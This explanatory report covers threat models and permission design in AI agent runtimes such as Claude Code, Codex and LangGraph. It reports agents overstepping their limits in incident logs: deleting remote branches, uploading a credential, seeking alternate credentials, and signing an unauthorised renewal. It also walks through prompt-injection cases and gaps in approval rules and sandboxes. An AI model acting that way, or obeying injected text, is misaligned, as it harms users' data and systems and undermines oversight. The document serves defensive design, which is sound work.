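# Threat models and permission design in AI agent runtimes and orchestration frameworks

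## How an agent runtime turns text into actions

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. On its own, the model only takes in text and produces text. It can write a command that deletes a folder, but the folder isn't deleted until another program, the agent runtime, runs the command. The runtime, which vendors also call a harness, supplies the text the model reads (the context), runs the function calls the model writes, and returns the results to the model. Examples include Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and OpenAI's Codex. Orchestration frameworks, which are libraries and services for building agents out of several tools, steps or cooperating agents, also contain a runtime.

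An agent's operator, the person or organization that deploys it, is responsible for what it does. The agent may follow hostile instructions hidden in a document, do something nobody asked for, or send private data to the wrong place. How much harm these failures cause depends heavily on the runtime's permission model, the rules for which actions run immediately, which need approval, and which the runtime refuses. Those rules are based on a threat model, a statement of what needs protection, from whom or what, and which components the designers assume they can trust.

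Designers disagree about what the main safeguard should be. Some require a person to approve each risky action, and some rely on the operating system to restrict the agent. Others rely on a second model, fixed rules about where data may flow, or permissions that cover a single task. Some frameworks leave the choice to the developer who deploys them. All of these safeguards apply at some point in the agent loop, the cycle that an agent repeats as it runs.

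### One pass through the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex runtime turns text into actions. Codex first assembles a prompt, which is a list of items. Each item in the initial list has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. The list contains general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a message about which files and networks the agent may access and when it should ask permission, any standing instructions the user keeps on disk, and a note of the current folder. The user's request comes last.

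The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request to run some function. A call to the shell, the program that runs typed commands, includes the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. Codex runs the command, appends the output to the list and sends the longer list back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without calling a tool, which may take hundreds of calls. In an example from Anthropic's developer documentation, a request to fix failing tests takes four passes. The agent runs the tests in the first, reads two files in the second, edits one and reruns the tests in the third, and reports the result in the fourth.

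The permission check comes after the model proposes a tool call and before the call executes. In Anthropic's description of its own loop, the model picks the tools, and the developer who embeds the loop controls whether the calls execute. The developer can list tools that run without asking and tools that never run, choose a mode for the rest, and attach hooks, which are ordinary code that inspects a call before it runs and can change or block it. A refusal goes back to the model as the result of the call without ending the loop, and the model typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

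Some of the limits in this arrangement are only text. Codex sends the model a message describing the sandbox (the operating system's limits on what a process can reach). The model might disregard that message, but the sandbox works regardless. Text instructions can also be lost during a long session. When the session outgrows the amount of text a model can take in, the runtime replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic cautions that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. A developer who typed "leave the main branch alone" three hours ago cannot be sure the model still has that instruction.

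The enforced limits also don't cover every tool equally. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools that come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting agents to outside tools and data, have to enforce their own guardrails. Two tools in the model's list can therefore run under very different restrictions.

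### Why the request and the stranger's text arrive together

Whatever a tool returns is added to the context. If the tool reads a web page, the page's text joins the same list as the user's request, and the model chooses its next action based on the whole list. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) formally models an agent as a function that takes its context and a set of incoming events, and returns a set of actions and a reply. User queries, tool results and passages from a database are different kinds of event, but they all enter the function through the same argument.

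Runtimes do label the items, and developers train models to respect the labels, but a label is weaker than an enforced boundary. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the difference using SQL, the language of database queries. Websites used to paste whatever a visitor typed into a query, so a visitor who typed SQL could make the database run it. Parameterised queries fixed this by ensuring that the database engine never treats the visitor's input as an instruction. David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because they only ever predict the next token (a fragment of text) from all the text so far. Marking some of the text as data, or training the model to favour instructions over data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C concludes that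 prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection was.

The term prompt injection dates from 2022 and means placing instructions in content an agent reads so that it does something its user did not ask for. In the direct form, the attacker types to the model, as when a guest at a smart-home panel tries to gain the owner's privileges. In the indirect form, the attacker has no access to the system and leaves the text where the agent will find it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code-completion tools, and compared processing untrusted retrieved text to executing arbitrary code. Agents with real powers were rare then but no longer are. The Hacker News (2026) reported a vulnerability from 2026, since patched, that let attackers take control of a coding agent through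 instructions in an issue on the code-hosting site GitHub.

The runtime can only partly filter out such text before the model sees it, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). The most effective real attacks have come to resemble social engineering, the craft of talking an employee into something, so recognising them is the same task as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI is more hopeful than David C about the models themselves. It expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a human would, though it adds that using one is not always feasible or cost-effective. Both advise building the system so that a successful manipulation does limited damage. The runtime and the systems behind it have to set that limit, because a model that has mistaken a stranger's instruction for its user's will make its next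 tool call as if it were part of the job.

### What a mistake can cost

Security engineers describe the danger using the terms "source" and "sink". A source is a way for an outsider to influence the agent. A sink is a capability that can do harm under that influence, such as sending a message, following a link or running a command. An attacker needs both, so removing either one stops the attack. Most designs focus on sinks because an agent that reads nothing from outside is of little use.

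OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds three measures. The reachable surface is the data, systems and destinations an agent can access and the actions it can take. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible after every enforced control has acted. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential thing the agent can bring about before a person or another system must decide. These measures can differ for the same agent. Suppose an agent reads customer cases and drafts replies that a person must approve before they go out. The approval step limits what the agent can send in those replies, but the agent has already read the sensitive records, and the step does not cover any other permitted path to the outside. OpenAI also points out that isolation comes from the environment a harness runs in and the controls around it, not from the presence of a harness alone.

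For a user's request *q*, Ji and colleagues define *T_q* as the smallest set of actions that would fulfil it. Any action τ ∉ *T_q* is privilege escalation, whoever or whatever caused it. The definition covers the details of a call as well as its kind, so a push to the right repository but the wrong branch counts as escalation. This definition is clean but hard to enforce, because *T_q* comes from an "oracle", as they acknowledge, and a runtime seldom has one. People hand a task to an agent largely because they do not know in advance which steps it will take.

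### The confused deputy and two older principles

The underlying problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. Users could also choose where the compiler put debugging output, and one user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission for that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

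No single piece of code was at fault. As Hardy describes it, the compiler held one authority from the user who ran it and another from the staff who installed it, and had no way to specify which one to use. Tymshare first added a command for switching between them, but soon found applications that needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify a file and grant the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a token for the output file, and could not give it one for the billing file without already having one.

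An agent that follows a stranger's instruction is in the same position as Tymshare's compiler, because it uses its own authority on a target the stranger chose. The agent's case is worse, though. Tymshare's programmers knew which line of the compiler served the user and which served the company, so they could attach the right authority to each. An agent's call comes out of one mixed context, and nobody can tell which part of that context produced it. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and cites a rule from an exchange between two developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Taken literally, the rule is very safe but often unworkable, because an agent that has read an outsider's bug report would lose access to the private code it was meant to repair. Much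 of the disagreement over design is about how far one can relax the rule and what must replace it.

Nearly all the proposals draw on two of the eight principles listed in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Least privilege holds that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, so it suits agents that may go wrong even without an attacker. Complete mediation requires that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." A companion principle, fail-safe defaults, denies access unless a rule permits it, so a gap in the rules blocks an action and someone notices. If access is allowed by default, a gap lets an action through and may go unnoticed.

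Least privilege and complete mediation are both hard to achieve in an agent runtime. Least privilege is hard because of the oracle problem, since someone has to grant the privileges before knowing which steps the agent will take. Complete mediation is hard because the runtime checks a tool call only once, but a single shell call may start a script that opens a thousand files, and only the operating system is in a position to check each access. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, as a standing "always allow" rule does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an example. When Claude Code enters auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions, it drops any rule that grants blanket access to the shell or to general-purpose script interpreters, because such a rule would let the commands most capable of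 causing damage bypass the reviewer.

### Four causes of a dangerous action

Prompt injection has had most of the attention, but it is one cause among several. Anthropic lists four.

- Overreach, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour: the agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but goes beyond what the user would approve. It uses a credential it happened to find, or deletes something that was in its way.
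- Honest mistake: the agent misjudges what an action will affect. It takes a shared resource for a test copy, or someone else's branch for its own.
- Prompt injection: planted instructions turn the agent from the user's task to the attacker's.
- A misaligned model: the agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice at the time, when its current models were of the Claude 4.6 generation, though it tests every release for it.

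The evidence for overreach comes from Anthropic's own incident log. Agents there deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a production database. In another entry, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. This last case could equally be called an honest mistake. The log gives no rate because it lists only incidents, not the total number of agent runs, but it shows that such incidents happen among engineers at the company that built the model.

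It is also evidence against an assumption common in security research, and made by Ji and colleagues, that agents exceed their privileges only when adversarial input prompts them to. A defence built on that assumption can track where hostile text travels and still fail to stop the agent from deleting the branches on its own initiative. Anthropic's approach is to block the dangerous action whatever caused it, which is sensible at the moment of action but depends on recognising the action as dangerous. OpenAI describes a harder case, in which an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that work can continue. The vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, so the payment passes every check, but the agent has signed a contract that nobody authorised it to sign.

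### A coding agent and a stranger's issue

One example makes the designs easier to compare. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a private repository. The only description of the bug is an issue, a report that a stranger filed on the project's public tracker. The agent has a shell, a token that lets it read from and write to the repository, and network access.

The sources are the issue, the documentation of any outside package the agent looks up, and any web page it opens. The sinks are the shell, the token and the network connection. The developer wants to protect the private code, any passwords or keys the agent can reach, and the integrity of the program that ships.

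Things can go wrong here with or without an attacker. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes nearly the same situation, in which an issue looks like an ordinary bug report but contains malicious instructions, and the agent sends part of the repository's history to a stranger's server. In a variant from OpenAI's enterprise guide, the repository contains instructions to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test, so the harm is to the code itself. Even when the issue is innocent, the agent may hit a login error partway through, search the machine for another credential that works, and use it. Anthropic's log records an agent doing the first half of this.

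An agent that runs under the developer's own account has the same access as the developer. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states that Claude Code can run any command the developer could run, so it can reach other projects on the same laptop and any cloud service the developer is logged in to. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the developer can undo a bad edit, but changes to remote databases or live deployments can't be undone this way. Unless something limits the agent's access, all of it is exposed to each of the four causes. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes Codex's default limits, a local sandbox with the network off and writing mostly confined to the project folder. The agent has to ask before going beyond them.

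**In a cloud container**, the agent works on a copy of the repository in an isolated environment on someone else's machine, so it has no access to the laptop. Codex's cloud version installs the packages it needs while the network is on, then by default removes the secrets and cuts the connection before the agent starts. Other vendors also limit what the agent's token allows. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* explains that only people with write access can set GitHub's cloud agent to work, that it can push only to branches reserved for it, and that the person who requested a change cannot approve it. The private code is still inside the container, however, because the agent needs it to fix the bug. If the operator turns the network back on, the stranger's issue could again cause the agent to send that code out. GitHub restricts its agent's internet access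 for this reason, and notes that the agent could also leak code by accident.

**With read-only tools.** An agent that can only read cannot push a bad change or delete a branch, but it can propose a fix for the developer to apply. That proposal may be wrong or slanted, since the issue can influence what the agent recommends as easily as what it does. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that an attacker could make a model give false summaries to a user who trusts them. A read-only agent that can browse also still has a sink, because a request for a web page goes to whoever runs the page and can carry information with it. OpenAI therefore has ChatGPT check the links it follows for data from the conversation.

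**Several cooperating agents** can share one task. Suppose one agent coordinates, a second reads the issue, a third edits the code and a fourth pushes the result. The split can help, because the agent that reads the stranger's text need not hold the token. It also creates new trust boundaries, points where requests pass between components with different privileges, and the record of where a request came from can be lost at each one. In Claude Code, as Anthropic describes it, a subagent receives the coordinating agent's instruction as if it were the user's message, so every task looks fully authorised to the subagent. Results passed back are also a risk. If text in the issue hijacks the agent that reads it, that agent's summary carries the stranger's instructions to an agent that never saw the issue and has no reason to suspect them. Ji and colleagues class this as a confused deputy attack,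 with a message between agents in place of the file name in Hardy's example. Anthropic runs one check before the handover, while the task is still recognisable as the agent's choice and not the user's, and another when the subagent returns its result, covering everything the subagent did.

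## Asking a person to approve actions

The most familiar safeguard for a coding agent is an approval prompt. Before a risky tool call, the runtime pauses, shows the developer the proposed action, and waits for an answer. Claude Code does this in its Manual mode.

### The case for asking

When a request is ambiguous, only the user knows what it was meant to cover. In Anthropic's incident log, an agent took a request to "clean up old branches" to include those on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Asking the user would have settled it. A second model that reviews the agent's actions also has trouble judging what the user meant. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its reviewer model had let through, it found that in most cases the model had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who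 asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change) has not mentioned overwriting the branch's history.

Approval also makes a person responsible for the decision. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), presents human approval at significant checkpoints as the way to make people "meaningfully accountable" for agents. The framework, from Singapore's media and technology regulator (IMDA), gives high-stakes and irreversible actions as examples of such checkpoints. Approval is easy to justify for irreversible actions, because a pause does little harm and nobody can take back a sent email or a dropped database table.

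Anthropic now steers most users away from approving each command, but it says auto mode is not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure."

### Rules, grants and modes

A runtime that asked about everything would be unusable, so operators write rules about when to ask. In Claude Code, an allow rule lets a tool call run without a prompt, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the call. Claude Code, not the model, enforces these rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, it checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A narrow rule therefore doesn't override a broad one that is checked earlier. If the operator denies every command that begins with "aws", Amazon's cloud tool, an allow rule for one harmless "aws" command has no effect.

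For shell commands, the rules are patterns that Claude Code matches against the command's text. An asterisk stands for any text, so `git log *` covers every command that begins with "git log". Before matching, Claude Code splits a compound command into its parts and removes certain wrappers, such as one that only sets a time limit. The whole command runs only if every part has permission, and one part that matches a deny rule blocks it. If Claude Code cannot parse a command, it asks for approval.

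A pattern can miss the same action written another way. A rule against commands that begin with "git push" doesn't match a push with an extra option between the two words. A miss by an allow rule usually causes one unnecessary prompt, but after a miss by a deny rule, the other rules and the mode determine what happens to an action the operator meant to forbid. Anthropic therefore warns that a deny or ask rule for a shell command "isn't a security boundary around the program", and refers operators who need one to the sandbox.

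In Claude Code, how long an approval lasts depends on the user's answer to the prompt. A plain yes covers one action. For file edits, a broader yes lasts until the session ends. For a shell command, "don't ask again" saves an allow rule that applies to every later session in that repository. If a developer saves a rule while fixing their own bug, it will still apply a month later, when the agent may be working from an issue that a stranger wrote. Claude Code offers the longer-lasting options only when the prompt can show everything they would allow.

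Modes set the starting point, and the rules then adjust it. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six:

| Mode | What runs without asking the user | What happens to other actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | Reading, and exploratory commands that a reviewer model approves | Edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| Manual | Reading | Claude Code asks |
| acceptEdits | Reading, plus edits and common file commands inside the project folder | Claude Code asks |
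| dontAsk | Read-only commands, and whatever a rule or hook approves in advance | Claude Code refuses |
| Auto | Reading, edits inside the project, and whatever else a reviewer model lets through | Claude Code blocks them and the agent tries another way |
| bypassPermissions | Almost everything | Deny rules still block and ask rules still prompt |

Every session used to start in manual mode. In current versions, according to Anthropic, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode unless someone has chosen another mode.

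### Why a rule for Python allows nearly everything

The rule `python *` lets the agent run any Python program. The agent can write that program into the command itself or into a file beforehand, and the program can delete files, read passwords, open network connections or start other shell commands. Claude Code checks its rules against the command, which begins with "python", and not against what Python does afterwards. A deny rule that protects a file of secrets covers Claude Code's own file tools and the file commands it recognises, but not a script that opens the file itself.

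The same is true of Node, which runs JavaScript, and of tools that launch other programs inside a container or development environment. Anthropic advises writing a separate rule for each command, naming both the launcher and the command it may run.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for the shell by June 2026. It says 5% allow any shell command outright and another 43% have interpreter rules that are "essentially equivalent in practice". Anthropic doesn't specify whether those two figures are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule effectively allowed the agent to run any shell command.

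A wildcard in a list of allowed commands can easily permit more than intended. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation page *Configure permissions* included `git * main` in a sample list of allowed commands. The current version warns against such patterns because the asterisk also covers an option that makes git run a program the caller chooses.

Auto mode suspends approval rules as broad as `python *`, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode. A developer who switches to Manual mode to review every action may therefore still have an old rule that approves nearly all of them automatically.

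### Where to place the approval

Manual mode asks the user to approve each command immediately before it runs. The user sees the exact command and can explain a refusal in a comment, which the agent receives. But the user has to answer many requests and judge each one without knowing which commands will follow.

In plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes up what it intends to change, and edits normally stay blocked until the user approves. The user can judge the whole plan while it is still easy to correct. Approving the plan doesn't mean approving each action that follows. The first option on the approval prompt also switches the session to auto mode, where a second model, rather than the user, checks whether the agent keeps to the plan. The user can choose to approve each edit instead.

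LangGraph, an orchestration framework from the company LangChain, lets developers choose where an agent pauses for approval. LangChain's *Interrupts* describes a function that the developer can call anywhere in a workflow. The workflow stops there, saves its state and waits indefinitely, so a reviewer can answer the next day. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a ready-made component that pauses before particular tools run. The reviewer can approve the call, edit it (to correct an email's recipient, for example), reject it with a reason, or answer in the tool's place. The developer can also add a condition so that only some calls pause, such as writes outside a working folder.

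This flexibility allows errors that a reviewer cannot see. When a workflow resumes, LangGraph reruns the interrupted step from its beginning. If the developer placed a database write before the pause, the write happens once before the reviewer sees the question and again after the reviewer answers. LangGraph also rechecks any condition that determines whether to pause. If the condition no longer requires a pause, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected it.

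An agent can be required to ask for approval before actions with particular kinds of consequence. Google's Chrome browser includes an agent that carries out tasks on websites. According to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), this agent needs the user's confirmation before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical records, and before it signs in with a saved password, which the model cannot read directly. Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase, a payment or a message. This check is weaker because the software has to recognise that a particular click amounts to a purchase, for example, whereas it identifies sensitive sites by comparing them with a fixed list.

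Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes an agent that has the user review a plan before the task starts. The agent may also hand control to the user to complete a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. The page lists buying something without the user's permission among the mistakes the agent might make, and holds the user responsible for unexpected purchases.

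### What a prompt cannot protect

Approval comes too late to protect what an agent has already read, as with the agent that drafts replies to customers, and in Manual mode Claude Code reads without asking. Commands that only print or search files run without a prompt in every mode, even on files outside the project folder, unless the operator turns on a setting that restricts this. Before the developer in the example sees a first prompt, the context may already contain the private code, the stranger's issue, and any password in a configuration file. The developer then has to catch every later call that could send any of it out. Chrome's plan review has a similar gap, because the agent chooses which sites to use and may share the user's personal information with them.

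The text of a command may not reveal what the command does. "npm test" runs whatever tests the project contains, and the agent may have rewritten them a minute earlier. Claude Code has special handling for some cases that Anthropic knows about. It requires approval when a command moves to another folder and then runs git, because git can execute scripts stored in that folder. On Windows, it also requires approval when an otherwise harmless command names a network location, because looking up the location can send the user's credentials to the machine there. These checks cover only problems that somebody has already noticed, and reading the command gives the user no better way to notice others.

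The approval prompt can also include the agent's own description of the action. Anthropic's sample prompt shows the description "Run the test suite" along with the command. Before its reviewer model sees a call, Anthropic removes such descriptions and all the agent's other prose so that the agent cannot persuade the model to make a bad decision. A human reviewer does see the description, which may be deceptive if hostile text has taken over the agent.

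Finally, someone has to be present to answer approval requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that a user who approves every file write and shell command can't start a large task and walk away. When Claude Code runs without a user present, it refuses any call that needs approval unless the operator has arranged approval in advance, which is safe but may leave the work unfinished. *Stop asking me* (2026), a user's guide to these settings, points out that the dontAsk mode also blocks the tool the agent uses to ask questions, so a task can stall without an answer. The operator can try to list every necessary action beforehand, but nobody knows the steps in advance. Alternatively, the operator can turn the prompts off inside an isolated container and rely on the container for protection.

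### Asking less often

Defenders of human approval reply that most of these problems come from asking too often and in the wrong places. Anthropic's figures offer some support, since users reject only 3% of individual permission prompts but 39% of plans. People may be judging plans more carefully, but plans may also deserve rejection more often.

In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published joint guidance on agents with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). According to CyberScoop, the guidance also calls for a person to approve high-impact actions, and makes system designers, not the agent, responsible for deciding which actions those are. This makes sense because an agent that has misunderstood its task is unlikely to flag its own mistake as high-impact. IMDA adds that organisations should regularly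 audit whether human oversight still works, because people tend to defer to an automated system that is usually right.

In the coding example, the developer could let the agent read, edit and test inside a container, and add a single ask rule for pushing the result. Claude Code applies ask rules even in auto mode, so the developer would get one question, once the finished change is ready to read. Similarly, Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

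A system that prompts less often must still recognise the important steps. An ask rule for pushes relies on a text pattern, and Chrome has to identify a purchase before it can ask about one. Approval works best when the person sees what will take effect, such as a payment with its amount and recipient, or the full text of a message. People can seldom tell this from a shell command, and the operating system should limit what the command can do once it runs.

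## Confining the agent with the operating system

A sandbox limits a command while it runs, so nobody has to work out beforehand what the command will do. The main argument for confinement is that the limit doesn't depend on the model's judgement. "An agent cannot be its own security authority," according to *Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft's October 2026 announcement of a sandbox for Windows. Microsoft's example is a coding agent that a developer asks to update a website. The agent needs to edit the site's repository, and it may need to read the production server's configuration to understand the setup. It might then decide that the fastest way to finish is to change the configuration, and break the live site. If the sandbox lets the agent read the configuration but not change it, the attempt fails. It would also fail if hostile text had hijacked the agent, or if the agent had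 mistaken the live server for a test copy. The agent can't edit the sandbox's rules either, so it can't grant itself more access.

Confinement also covers Python and test scripts, which approval rules handle poorly. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that when Codex starts git, a package manager or a test runner, that program inherits the same limits. If an agent rewrites a project's tests and then runs "npm test", the new tests still can't open a network connection that the sandbox forbids. This comes much closer to Saltzer and Schroeder's complete mediation than checking the command's text does, because the operating system checks each access as it happens. Confinement also spares the user many prompts, since Codex can read, edit and test inside a boundary without asking again once the user has accepted it.

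### Two separate settings in Codex

In Codex, the sandbox mode controls what a command can technically do, and a separate setting, the approval policy, controls when the agent must stop and ask. Unless a later date is given, the details of Codex below come from OpenAI's documentation as of May 2026.

Codex has three common sandbox modes. In read-only mode, it can inspect files. In workspace-write mode, it can also edit files and run commands within the project. Danger-full-access mode removes the sandbox.

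The approval policies also come in three common forms. Under "untrusted", Codex asks before running any command outside a small set that it knows only reads. Under "on-request", it asks only when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, and under "never" it doesn't ask at all. These are the main combinations:

| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| read-only | on-request | Codex reads files and answers questions. It asks before editing, running commands or using the network. |
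| read-only | never | Codex can only read. This suits automated runs with nobody present. |
| workspace-write | untrusted | Codex reads and edits files in the project, but asks before running untrusted commands. |
| workspace-write | on-request | Codex reads, edits and runs commands in the project. It asks before editing files elsewhere or using the network. |
| danger-full-access | never | Codex has no sandbox and never asks. OpenAI advises against this. |

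Because the settings are separate, turning off the prompts doesn't widen the sandbox. A read-only agent that never asks for approval is still read-only and works within that limit. The operator can also keep some kinds of prompt and have Codex reject the rest automatically, or send requests to a reviewer model, which also leaves the sandbox unchanged.

When Codex starts, it checks whether the folder is under version control. If it is, Codex recommends workspace-write with on-request approval; otherwise, it recommends read-only. This makes sense because version control lets a developer inspect and undo the agent's edits. Codex may also stay in read-only mode until the user marks the folder as trusted.

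### Which files the agent can change

In workspace-write mode, Codex can write to the current folder and to temporary folders such as `/tmp`, and the operator can add others. The project's `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders remain read-only, along with everything in them. If `.git` is a pointer to a folder elsewhere, that folder is read-only too.

These folders are probably protected because they can affect what happens after the command ends. Git can run scripts stored in `.git`, and `.codex` can hold settings for Codex itself. An agent that could write there might arrange for code to run later without a sandbox, or loosen its own limits. However, Git also stores commits in `.git`, so the agent has to ask before it can commit its own bug fix.

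These defaults restrict where Codex can write. A newer feature, the permission profile, also lets developers stop it from reading certain files. OpenAI's *Permissions*, as of July 2026, describes a profile as a named policy that combines file and network rules. *Codex Permission Profiles*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, gives the example of rules for all files ending in ".env", where developers often keep passwords.

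If any configuration file that Codex loads still contains the older sandbox mode setting, Codex uses the older settings instead of the default profile. A developer could write a rule in that profile to protect the password files and not notice that Codex is ignoring it. An administrator can prevent this by setting a list of allowed profiles, which makes Codex use profiles.

### Network access

Codex gives local commands no network access by default. In the example of the stranger's issue, this removes the most dangerous sink. A hijacked agent could still read the private code, but its shell commands couldn't send it over the network unless the developer approved the connection.

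An operator who wants to let Codex's commands reach only some destinations has to change two settings. The first turns on the network, which alone gives commands unrestricted access. The second turns on a proxy, a program that forwards traffic only to permitted destinations, but it has no effect while the network is off. With both on, Codex blocks every outside destination until the operator lists the ones to allow.

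In the list, an entry for `example.com` matches only that domain, `*.example.com` matches subdomains such as `api.example.com` but not `example.com` itself, and `**.example.com` matches both. A lone `*` allows any public destination not covered by a deny rule, because deny rules always override allow rules. Codex also blocks connections to the user's own machine and to private networks by default, even when an allowed domain resolves to a private address.

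That last check is vulnerable to DNS rebinding, in which an attacker changes the address behind a domain name after the check has passed. OpenAI says its check reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, and advises operators who expect such attacks to also filter traffic at a lower layer.

Codex has a separate setting for web search. By default, it searches a cache of web results that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. A cached search sends no request to the website, so an attacker who runs the site can't collect data from the agent that way. The cached text may still contain hostile instructions, so OpenAI advises treating it as untrusted. In full-access mode, search switches to live results.

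The network limits on commands don't apply in the same way to Codex's connections to outside apps and MCP tools. For those, Codex relies partly on labels set by whoever built the tool. It may ask for approval when a tool is labelled as having side effects, and it always asks when an action is labelled as destructive. These checks work only if the labels are correct.

### Enforcement on each operating system

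Codex uses a different mechanism on each system:

- On macOS, it runs commands under Seatbelt, a sandbox built into the operating system, with a profile that matches the chosen mode.
- On Linux, it uses bubblewrap, which gives a process a restricted view of the machine's files, and seccomp, which filters the requests a process can make to the core of the operating system.
- On Windows, it uses a native Windows sandbox, or the Linux one if the user runs Codex in Windows Subsystem for Linux 2, a Linux environment within Windows.

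*Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026), a post from November, covers the same three systems. Bolin explains that OpenAI wanted Codex to work in the user's existing environment, within file and network limits that the user controls. The post also gives an example of putting an MCP server in the sandbox, so operators can confine some of the tools that Codex's sandbox doesn't cover automatically.

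Linux users should install bubblewrap before using the sandbox, and on Ubuntu 24.04 they may also have to load an extra security profile. If that profile isn't available, OpenAI's instructions offer a setting that lets the sandbox run but disables one of Ubuntu's own security restrictions across the whole machine.

The sandbox may not work inside Docker, a common container system, because the container can block features that Codex needs. In that case, OpenAI recommends using the container as the boundary and running Codex inside it with full access. It recommends this only for trusted repositories and warns that a malicious project could steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials.

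### Removing secrets before the agent starts

Codex runs each cloud task in two phases, inside a container that OpenAI manages. In the first phase, setup, Codex installs the project's packages over the network, and the container holds any secrets the operator has configured, such as a password for a private package store. The agent starts work in the second phase, after Codex has removed the secrets and, by default, turned off network access.

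The order matters because the agent reads the stranger's issue only in the second phase. By then the configured secrets have been removed from the container, and no wording in the issue can make the agent reveal a password that isn't there. Turning the network back on doesn't restore the secrets.

This arrangement protects against a manipulated agent, but the setup phase is still risky because installing a package often runs code from that package while both the secrets and the network are available. The design also prevents the agent from downloading another package if it discovers halfway through a task that it needs one, and from running a test that logs in to a database with one of the removed passwords.

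### The boundary in Claude Code

Claude Code has a sandbox too, but the user has to turn it on. As of December 2026, Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes it as a boundary that the operating system enforces around shell commands and the processes they start. The user chooses which files and network domains those commands can reach. Claude Code's file tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside the sandbox, so the ordinary permission rules have to control them. A user who blocks a folder in the sandbox settings still needs a separate permission rule to keep the file tools out.

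Turning on the sandbox doesn't necessarily reduce the number of prompts, because sandboxed commands still go through the usual permission checks unless the user chooses auto-allow mode, which can run them without asking. In Codex's default setup, by contrast, a command can run without a prompt because it is sandboxed.

Teaching slides from the University of Texas at Austin list common misunderstandings about agent permissions, including the belief that the sandbox is on by default. Someone who moves from Codex to Claude Code could easily make this mistake, because Codex's sandbox is on by default.

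### Microsoft's containers for Windows

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) is a toolkit for agent developers. The developer writes a policy that lists the files and network destinations a program needs, and MXC applies it using whatever sandbox suits the system. The developer can put only model-written code inside the container, or the plugins and tools, or the harness, or the entire agent. Anything outside the container keeps its usual access.

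Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), which introduced MXC in June, describes several levels of separation. Process isolation restricts a single program and is quick enough for a coding agent that runs many short commands. Session isolation gives the agent its own Windows account, separate from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices. Windows can then attribute each action to the agent or to the person, whereas the actions of an agent working under the developer's account look like the developer's in the records. Microsoft also planned very small virtual machines for riskier work, because research had shown models getting better at escaping sandboxes.

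Early versions of MXC weren't ready for this role. Microsoft warned in the preview's instructions that some policies allowed too much and that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently." According to *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a user's published notes on the project, Microsoft removed the warning on October 6, 2026, the day before the first stable release. According to the same notes, no underlying sandbox changed at the same time, and the virtual machine options were still experimental. Some earlier gaps had closed, though. For example, the Windows version now enforced rules that deny access to particular paths, which the preview did not support.

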